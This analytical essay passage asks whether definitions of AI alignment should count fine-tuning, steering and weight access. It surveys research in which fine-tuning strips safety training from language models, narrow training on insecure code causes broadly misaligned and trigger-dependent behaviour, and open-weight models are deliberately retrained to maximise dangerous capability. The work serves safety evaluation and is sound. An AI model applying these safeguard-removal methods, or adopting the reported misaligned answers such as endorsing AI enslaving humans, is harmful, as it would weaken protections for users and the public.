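Steering can also be part of a product's normal operation. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic at first planned to steer Fable 5, without telling the user, in a narrow set of cases where the model might help someone develop frontier AI models. The company dropped the hidden intervention within 48 hours, after strong criticism. If the company had gone ahead, a test of the unsteered model would not have shown how the product behaved in those cases.

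If a developer adds the same vector to a layer's activations at every position for every request, the vector works like a bias, a constant that many neural networks store among their weights and add at a given layer. The developer could save the vector in the model's file and get identical replies without steering software. A definition that counts constant steering vectors as contexts therefore also counts one small kind of change to the weights.

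## Should fine-tuning count?

Saving a steering vector in a model's file changes a few of its weights, while fine-tuning can change all of them. If a worst-case definition allows every possible change to the weights, all models get the same score, so the stronger form of the triviality objection is provably correct. But people fine-tune models every day for ordinary reasons, and even harmless training data can undo some of a model's safety training, so there is a good case for counting fine-tuning as a context.

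### Why every model gets the same score

A network's architecture is its fixed structure, including the number of layers and how they connect, and its weights are the numbers that fill in that structure. Let θ be the full list of a model's weights and Δ a change to them, so the altered model has weights θ + Δ. Let ρ(x, φ) be the misbehaviour rate of a network with weights φ on the text x.

Suppose the context class C contains every text combined with every weight change. Once someone has made the change, only the new weights affect the reply, so the worst-case rate of a model M with weights θ is

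W(M, C) = supremum over x and Δ of ρ(x, θ + Δ).

Now pick any weights φ that the architecture allows. The change Δ = φ − θ turns θ into φ. As Δ runs through all possible changes, θ + Δ therefore runs through all possible weights, wherever it started, and

W(M, C) = supremum over x and φ of ρ(x, φ).

The formula no longer depends on the original weights θ. Every model with this architecture has the same W, because fine-tuning can turn any one of them into any other.

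For example, suppose two networks have a single weight each, 3 in the first and 8 in the second, and such a network behaves worst when its weight is 20. Adding 17 to the first weight and 12 to the second brings both to 20, so the two networks have the same worst case.

For real language models, the shared score is 1. If, for some weights and some text, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step produces an unacceptable reply, then changing the final weights to multiply all the token scores by a large number can bring the probability of that reply arbitrarily close to 1. This works for any architecture that can produce even one bad reply, so models with different architectures also get the same score.

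The same substitution has a mirror image. Instead of the most damaging weight change, take the most beneficial one, and measure how the resulting model does on its worst text:

infimum over Δ of [supremum over x of ρ(x, θ + Δ)] = infimum over φ of [supremum over x of ρ(x, φ)].

This value doesn't depend on θ either. It is close to zero, because some weights give a network that answers everything with the same polite refusal. If a model counted as misaligned because some weight change would be harmful, it would also count as alignable because some weight change would be beneficial. Both labels would fit every model, including one deliberately trained to do harm. The two results describe what an architecture can do and tell us nothing about what any developer has done with it.

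The proof works only if every set of weights can be reached from every other. If changes are limited to a size of 15 in the one-weight example, the second network can still reach 20, but the first can only reach 18, so their scores can differ. Restricting the form of a change is less effective than restricting its size. Many of the studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a compact correction to some of the weight matrices instead of adjusting each weight separately. One such correction can reach only some of the possible weights, but enough of them added together can produce any change to those matrices.

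Prompts don't make all models tie in this way, because a prompt leaves θ unchanged. The worst-case rate over texts alone is the supremum over x of ρ(x, θ), which still depends on θ. The proof would carry over only if, for any two models, some prompt made the first behave like the second, and no prompt changes the behavior of a network that ignores its input. How much prompts can change a model's behavior therefore depends on the model, while how much unrestricted weight changes can do so does not.

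### Ten examples in 2023

Many of the models people talk to are fine-tuned versions of other models. A hospital might train a model on its own discharge letters, and a shop might train one on past conversations with customers. A definition could exclude weight changes altogether, but it would then not cover whether the original model's good behaviour survives this kind of training.

Worst-case definitions of alignment often don't count fine-tuning as a context. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where the only setting they could control was the number of passes through the data. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories prohibited by the developers' usage policies, and used GPT-4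 to grade the replies.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to make it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Its developer had presumably used thousands or millions of examples to train it to refuse. Fine-tuning on ten other examples with no explicitly toxic content had much the same effect on both models, so a provider could not rely on screening customers' data for harmful content. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sets also weakened safety, though less.

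Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for caution.

### Harmless data, repeated with care

A later experiment gives a better idea of how reliable the effect is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, each on two popular collections of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. The versions they used each had 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made during training) and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

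They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and measured what share each model fulfilled. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased that share. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of that spread comes from random sampling of the replies, but someone comparing two safety methods with one run each could easily mistake a chance difference for a real improvement.

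In the schema, a context includes one particular weight change, so "trained on Dolly" describes a family of contexts, one for each seed. A worst-case definition uses the worst of them, but a company planning a single training run may care more about the average.

To find out what caused the damage, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on those did far less harm, and one pass through the self-written version of Dolly even made the model safer. This suggests that the unfamiliar content or style of the data causes most of the damage, and that the training procedure causes little by itself.

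The fulfilled requests varied in seriousness. One tuned Llama model "fulfilled" a request for political insults with a bland remark about the economy, while the tuned Mistral model wrote a list of abuse. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after training than before. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures to customers' models. If so, the intervention included those measures as well as the customer's data, and the result is weak evidence about how the same weights would behave after training on the data alone.

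### One prompt and fifteen models

Deliberate attacks need very little data. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that training on a single harmful prompt, with no example answer, had reliably removed the safety behaviour of 15 open-weight language models. Developers normally use the same technique to make models better behaved. The prompt was fairly mild, but the models became more permissive about many unrelated kinds of harm. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became more vulnerable in every SORRY-Bench category.

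*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the announcement, covers models with 7 to 20 billion parameters from six families, including reasoning models. It used five safety and six usefulness benchmarks. On average, the method removed more safety behaviour than the best existing techniques, and the models stayed largely as useful as before. It also worked on an image generator.

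Training on a single prompt involves more than a single step, since the model writes many replies to the prompt and learns from all of them. But the result makes it hard to argue that only massive retraining could undo safety training. It also shows that the tie among models doesn't depend on the far-fetched weight changes in the proof. Fifteen models from several developers all failed under an intervention that any user with suitable hardware could carry out. Microsoft adds that current safety training reduces harmful output in many real deployments, which is compatible with these results.

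### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In the studies so far, training made models more willing to carry out harmful requests. Training on one narrow task can also have a stranger effect, called emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions on unrelated topics.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while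 a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. In the third control, they trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with them but didn't become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model unsafe in at least two ways, and a test for one may miss the other.

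The effect occurred even with data that look almost meaningless. A model instructed to be evil wrote number sequences in which numbers like 666 came up often. Models trained on these sequences gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had a similar format to the training data. In another variant, the model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

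Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attempted the largest replication to find out how common emergent misalignment is. They point out that Betley's team had picked the eight main questions because the answers were interesting, and that on 48 questions fixed in advance the rate of misaligned answers was 6%. In their own test, models completed 240 unfinished sentences. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted emergent misalignment only where the insecure version did significantly worse.

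GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds, and three more showed it with one. Larger models tended to show it more severely, with a correlation of 0.67. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. That is less surprising, since the test includes questions about harm and safety, which are close to what the models were trained on.

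A still newer benchmark compares starting models under one fixed procedure. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on about 3,200 test items, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the rise in the misbehaviour rate divided by the largest possible rise. A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it rose 40 of a possible 80 points.

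| Starting model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and size doesn't predict the shift. Both of the consistent cases in the earlier replication were above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model here has 70 billion, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Still, choosing a small model may not avoid the problem, because Ministral is small and has it.

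Some of the spread may not reflect susceptibility to misalignment. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score could be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the LoRA corrections didn't modify the part of the network that passes information between tokens, which may be why the model barely changed. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once, which is a weakness given how much seeds mattered in the other studies.

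Even so, the results differ from Microsoft's for the three models in both studies, Ministral-3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. Microsoft's deliberate attack removed the safety behaviour of all three, while the fixed data sets shifted Ministral more than twice as far as the other two. Models that are equally vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the training can therefore still respond differently to the same training.

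### Can better training habits prevent it?

A developer could avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early if the model learned its task before the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that this often works for insecure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. With GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they could not access, training at a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. With medical advice, they could not avoid misalignment on the main test and keep 90% of the task learning in any run. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about early stopping even for code, because their Qwen model was still improving at the task after misalignment began to appear.

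A model that looks fine after such a remedy may still have the problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early had mostly kept the problem from showing up in answers to neutral questions. The early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code, so in that case stopping early had prevented the problem.

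Other remedies have a similar flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use. All three made misaligned answers rarer, but the remaining ones depended on triggers in the prompt, some of them entirely innocent. A worst-case rate over prompts is designed to catch such cases, which an average over ordinary prompts would largely miss.

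A more sceptical paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), also produced misalignment through narrow training but found it brittle and sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. Differences in reply length accounted for much of why a handful of good examples at first appeared to reverse the misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned through repeated rounds of training.

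For a worst-case definition, brittleness is not much comfort, because even one dangerous run in six sets the worst case.

### Is a prompt just a weaker kind of training?

In Millière's account of in-context learning, a prompt works like a short course of training. If this is right, prompts also teach the model, so we can't count prompts as contexts and exclude fine-tuning on the grounds that only fine-tuning teaches the model anything.

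Emergent misalignment allows a more direct comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which putting examples about medicine or security in the prompt, without changing the weights, led to broad misalignment in 2% to 17% of answers. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. Prompts can thus do some of what fine-tuning does, though apparently not all of it.

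Formal work on "prompt tuning", in which the weights stay fixed and the experimenter searches for the best vectors to put in front of the input, addresses how much a prompt can do. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so any limit on what they can achieve also applies to ordinary text.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, there is a data set of two examples that no prompt of any length can teach a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), although a change to its weights can. Both examples end in the same token, but the correct outputs for that token differ. Through attention, the token collects information from the rest of its own example and from the prompt. The prompt's contribution points in the same direction in both examples, and only its share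 of the mixture varies. If the two correct outputs require shifts in incompatible directions, no prompt can produce both. Fine-tuning can, because the feed-forward part of the layer receives a different vector for each example and can learn to map each to the correct output.

In an experiment with three data sets of this kind, adding more prompt vectors stopped helping after a certain point, while fine-tuning brought the error almost to zero.

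But Wang and colleagues also proved that a transformer can be flexible enough to approximate any function in a very broad class, to any chosen accuracy, given the right prompt. For that network, prompts can do nearly everything that weight changes can, at least within that class. What a prompt can do therefore depends on the network. Networks like this may never exist outside a proof, though. According to a calculation in a later paper, a related construction would need a prompt of size greater than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short examples.

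*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) considers any fixed transformer with any number of layers, rather than specially constructed ones. It proves that the number of input–output pairs a transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. The proof shows that only a limited number of prompts differ enough to produce noticeably different outputs. If there are more possible lists of answers than such prompts, no prompt can produce most of those lists.

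In a simplified version for ordinary text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ⁿ prompts of n tokens. There are 2ᵏ ways to answer k yes-or-no questions, so prompts of n tokens can produce every possible set of answers only if k is at most about 15.6n. A prompt of 100 tokens can therefore fix at most about 1,560 arbitrary answers. The same counting gives a far higher limit for fine-tuning, because the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, hold 128 billion bits, as much as a prompt of about 8 billion tokens.

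Meyer and colleagues also prove that there is a maximum number of pairs no matter how long the prompt gets, but it is too large for anyone to reach, so it does not amount to a difference in kind. Their formula puts the maximum at roughly (2Lr)ᵈ pairs or more, where d is the number of entries in an activation vector, r is the largest size a token's vector can have, and L measures how strongly the network's output can react to a change in its input. With Lr = 1 and d = 768 (small by today's standards), that is more than 10²³¹ pairs.

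These theorems are about memorising arbitrary data, and getting a model to misbehave usually requires much less. Wolf and colleagues estimate that a prompt of a few sentences is enough, because the bad behaviour is already in the model and the prompt only has to select it. A limit on how many new facts a prompt can teach doesn't prevent this kind of misbehaviour. The limit matters more when the harm depends on knowledge the model never had, since a large fine-tuning data set can supply far more of that knowledge than any prompt could.

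For the behaviours that safety training suppresses, moderate fine-tuning looks like a stronger version of prompting, except that its effects last. That difference isn't a good enough reason to count prompting and exclude fine-tuning. A better reason, from the proof about weight changes, is that unrestricted fine-tuning can replace the original weights entirely, and the reply is then no longer evidence about the original model. With a prompt of any length, the original weights still compute every word of the reply.

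### Three questions about one model

Much of the disagreement about whether fine-tuning should count comes from using a single score to answer three separate questions.

One question is whether the tuned model is aligned, which needs no special definition. The tuned model M′ has its own weights, so one can calculate its worst-case rate over prompts as for any other model. A company that deploys M′ should calculate this rate regardless of what tests the original model's developer ran, because the studies above give no reason to assume that the earlier results still hold.

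Whether fine-tuning can make a model harmful is a separate question from whether the original model was aligned. If someone copies a model and trains the copy to do harm, the original still gives the same replies as before. Most people would likewise agree that if a year in a corrupt office would make an accountant dishonest, that doesn't show the accountant is dishonest now.

One could measure how easily the original model becomes the misaligned version by the smallest amount of training, in examples, steps or money, that raises the worst-case rate above the limit e. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, this was at most ten examples and $0.20. The proof shows that all models can be trained into the same misaligned version, but not that they all need the same amount of training.

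If a worst-case rate includes fine-tuning, the same score of 1 could belong to a model that already misbehaves, one that would misbehave after an afternoon of harmless training, or one that would misbehave only if somebody rebuilt it from scratch.

The answers can also conflict. In the insecure-code experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models with the best initial alignment scores tended to lose the most alignment, even after controlling for model size. They caution that this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A model that starts with a high score also has more room to drop. Still, a developer could in principle make a model better behaved but more easily misaligned by fine-tuning, and a single score would hide this.

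Fragility seems to depend partly on the original model, as well as on the data used to fine-tune it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before any narrow training, and from these they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, a developer could estimate which questions a model is likely to give misaligned answers to after narrow training, without first having to train it.

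## Does the answer depend on who can reach the weights?

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training only if someone can fine-tune the model, and a person typing into a chat app can't. One could therefore define the class of contexts by access, including only those that someone can actually bring about.

The idea comes from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts begin by listing who might attack a system and what those people can do. A bank's website has to withstand anything a stranger can send over the internet, but the bank needs different defences against an engineer with a key to the server room. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the method to AI models that anyone can download. They ask analysts to name the attackers and their resources first, because a lone hacker and a state agency will attempt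 the same misuse in different ways.

### One set of weights, offered four ways

Suppose a company has trained a single model and is deciding how to offer it.

| How the company offers the model | What an outsider can change | What the company can do after a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The user's text | Rewrite the system prompt, add classifiers, ban users, withdraw the model |
| API | Also the system prompt and, for some models, a prefill | Add classifiers, ban customers, withdraw the model |
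| API with fine-tuning | Also the weights, through training on the company's servers | The same, and screen the training data |
| Open weights | Everything, including the activations | Publish a better version and hope that people switch to it |

Each row allows everything in the row above, so the worst-case rate W can only rise or stay the same on the way down.

The third row covers a wide range of services. OpenAI's service gave GPT-3.5 Turbo customers little control over the training, but Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers supply their own data, measure of error and training procedure. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) places such services between an ordinary API and open weights. Customers can push a model further towards misuse than they could with prompts, but the provider can monitor them and cut off their access.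 Whether all models tie at this level depends on what training the provider allows.

Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can revoke access to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

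An open-weight model therefore permanently gets the largest possible class of interventions, which includes every change to the weights. All open-weight models then have a W of 1, by the proof about unrestricted weight changes. The access principle gives a usable definition for chat apps, but that definition can't distinguish between open-weight models, which are the easiest to alter.

It also discards differences that matter to people who use open-weight models without modifying them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the company's own open-weight model, Inkling, with five others on the adversarial prompts of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Scores range from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78.0% for Inkling. A firm that plans to run one of these models unaltered would want to know about this gap, even though an attacker with the weights could lower both scores.

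### Who is "someone", and what "can" they do?

The company's own engineers can do anything to any of its models. If they count as "someone", even the chat app belongs in the bottom row of the table, so the principle must specify who the attacker is.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a model fully, and well-resourced actors have about as much money and expertise as a model's developer. With a closed model, the developer can admit some of these people and exclude others. With an open-weight model, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have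 already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The least skilled attackers can therefore get many of the same altered models as the most skilled.

It is also unclear how easy something has to be before someone "can" do it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and running it at full precision takes about two terabytes of graphics memory, which 16 Nvidia H200 chips can provide. Anyone may download it, but few people own the hardware to run it, let alone retrain it.

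Prompts raise the same difficulty, because an attacker can type any text into a chat app but may have no way of finding the text that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. If a prompt counts as a context only once an attacker could find it, a closed model's context class may grow when another company releases a similar open-weight model.

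### The day the weights leak

Suppose a company offers its model only through a chat app. The model's worst-case rate over user prompts is 0.02 and the limit e is 0.05, so it passes. Then an employee posts the weights on a file-sharing site. Strangers can now fine-tune the model, so its class includes every weight change, W rises to 1, and the model fails. By the access principle, the leak made the model misaligned, even though nobody had changed it and a customer who sends the same message before and after the leak gets replies drawn from the same probabilities.

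In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA 1 model to approved researchers only, and in March the weights leaked to the public. Kapoor and colleagues cite the model as an example of how hard such restrictions are to enforce. If a thief copied the weights without posting them, the developer might not know that its model had become misaligned, and testing the model would not reveal it.

The verdict can also improve without any change to the model. Suppose a model's worst-case rate is 0.40 when its API accepts prefills and 0.02 when it doesn't. If the company drops prefills, as Anthropic did for most customers with Claude Opus 4.6, the model now passes. Similarly, OpenAI's models would have smaller context classes once the company finishes winding down its fine-tuning service.

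People can use Inkling through Tinker, through other companies' APIs or by downloading it. The same weights therefore have at least three context classes at the same time and could get different verdicts depending on the class.

If a model is locked in a vault where nobody can send it any input, its context class is empty. A statement about every member of an empty class is automatically true, so the model would count as perfectly aligned until somebody opened the vault, even if its developer had trained it to help poisoners.

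Counting every context that anyone might ever bring about would avoid these jumps, because the class would include the consequences of a leak from the start. But thieves might steal any company's weights, or the company might publish them, so closed models would get the same class as open ones and all of them would rank equally.

### Do safety claims belong to the model?

A defender of the access principle can accept all this and reply that safety claims are about deployments. The leak on Tuesday made the world more dangerous, and an assessment that stayed the same would not have reflected the added danger.

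People who manage these risks often think this way. According to guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, as well as on its openness. Tse and colleagues go further and let the acceptable level of capability vary with how well a society can withstand the harm. By their reasoning, weights that are too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable in a few years if defences improve enough.

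Thinking in terms of deployments also corrects the four-way table's mistake of treating "open weights" as a single deployment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor have all used Chinese open-weight models. A customer using an assistant built on such a model has no more access to its weights than a Claude user has to Claude's. The access principle would give that assistant a small context class and the same weights on a criminal's computer a large one, which is sensible if the aim is to assess risk.

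Whether a model counts as aligned shouldn't depend on how it is deployed, though. A tiger behind thick glass is safe to stand next to, but it isn't tame, and removing the glass would endanger visitors without changing the tiger. We need a word that describes the tiger itself because someone may have to decide whether to remove the glass. A company deciding whether to publish its model's weights similarly needs a description of the model that doesn't depend on whether the weights are public.

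Tying alignment to access would also give developers odd incentives. A company could make its model "better aligned" by removing a feature from the API, while a company that published its weights would get no credit for any amount of safety training. Removing a feature may well be a good decision, but the company can accurately say that its product is safer without calling the model better aligned.

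Access is still a good guide to which tests to run. If outsiders will be able to fine-tune a model, its developer should find out beforehand what they could turn it into.

### Training a model to do harm before publishing it

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

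OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools.

First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a computer terminal to work in.

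They then compared the results with those of three open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its risk policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The table shows how the retrained gpt-oss did in OpenAI's own biology tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
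|---|---|---|
| Unwritten, practical knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The long-answer test shows why refusal rates can mislead. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even with extra training aimed at that skill. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

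Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and its failures mostly came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every version scored below o3, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. These results are from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about current models. Thinking Machines Lab notes that by April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits for them.

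Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models without retraining the rivals, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But their training sets were fairly small and their software tools basic, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

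### Tests of later releases

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by October 2025. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released that year, one from each organisation, and found that only gpt-oss came with a report on tampering tests. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar study before it released Inkling in July 2026. It made versions of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked at weapons and cybersecurity. Like OpenAI, the company was judging a model it wanted to publish, and it concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its model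 card doesn't include scores for the altered versions, so readers can't check the comparison as they can for gpt-oss.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights last. A staged release lets a developer stop if testers find something alarming. (If the weights stayed the same throughout, the access principle implies that GLM-5.3 became less aligned at each stage, as a result of Z.AI's caution in checking it.)

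Tse and colleagues want such testing to become standard. They recommend judging a closed model as its provider deploys it, but an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced attacker could extract through fine-tuning. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as an open problem, and Casper and colleagues point out that the results depend heavily on the attacker's choices, such as training data and learning rate.

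### From willingness to ability

After the first stage of retraining, gpt-oss hardly ever refused an unsafe request, and its misbehaviour rate was close to 1. Earlier work had shown that similar training also removes the safeguards of other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues therefore asked how much help the willing model could give and whether attackers could already get as much elsewhere, rather than whether a model can be made willing to do harm.

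Let h(m) be the highest score on some dangerous task that a particular attacker could get out of model m. If M is a new model, its added risk on that task is roughly

h(M) − the largest h(m) among the models already available,

or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose that an attacker could already get scores of 55 and 60 from two published models. A new model that could reach 63 adds 3 points, and one that could reach only 45 adds nothing. All four models have a worst-case rate of 1.

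Subtraction alone doesn't distinguish between new open-weight models, because if we subtracted worst-case rates, every one would score 1 − 1 = 0. The comparison is informative because it measures ability instead of willingness.

Models with the same architecture would tie even on ability if attackers had no limits. The proof about weight changes works for any score that depends only on the final weights, so an attacker who could set every weight at will could get the same h from any two of them. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by assuming an attacker with a large but finite budget. Within that budget, they removed nearly all refusals but could not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level overall. Expertise is much harder to add than willingness to do harm, so added risk can still distinguish models whose worst-case rates have become identical. The difference would shrink if training a highly capable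 model became cheap.

Added risk does not measure alignment, however. A malicious model adds no risk if it is too weak to help anyone, and a highly capable, scrupulous model could add a great deal once attackers have its weights. Added risk also changes when other companies publish models, even if the model being assessed stays the same. That was a serious flaw in a definition of "aligned", but it is harmless here because added risk is explicitly relative to what already existed.

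The choice of baseline can determine the result. A model that explains a pathogen accurately adds little risk if the user could have read the same facts online. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six had not fully analysed the marginal (added) risk. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, though AI has since become far better at that. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run many of these models on a laptop or phone.

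The attacker matters as much as the baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker by six attributes, including money, prior knowledge and available time, before they run any tests. A developer that chose the attacker after seeing the results could pick one who got little out of the model. Medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance for a similar reason.

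A score may also not reflect how easy a model is to use. Thinking Machines Lab considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous capabilities more accessible. A model with no new capabilities could still add risk if it made dangerous ones available to many more people.

The most serious weakness is that small additions accumulate. If ten developers in turn publish a model 3 points more dangerous than the best one available, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they raise the danger by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A developer that follows this advice needs a fixed level of capability above which it won't publish, however small the step from the previous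 model.

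## Can tests that alter the model support a claim about prompts?

A developer whose model is only available through a chat app may care only about prompts and define alignment in terms of them. The developer can still test the model in other ways, because the context class determines which behaviour the definition is about, and a test can be anything that helps predict that behaviour. For example, a tester can fine-tune a copy of the model to learn how the original would behave on its worst prompt, without counting fine-tuning as a context.

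A search through prompts gives only a lower bound on W, the worst-case rate, which is the reason to look beyond them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. They propose adding tampering attacks, much as engineers design a building to withstand several times the load they expect it to carry.

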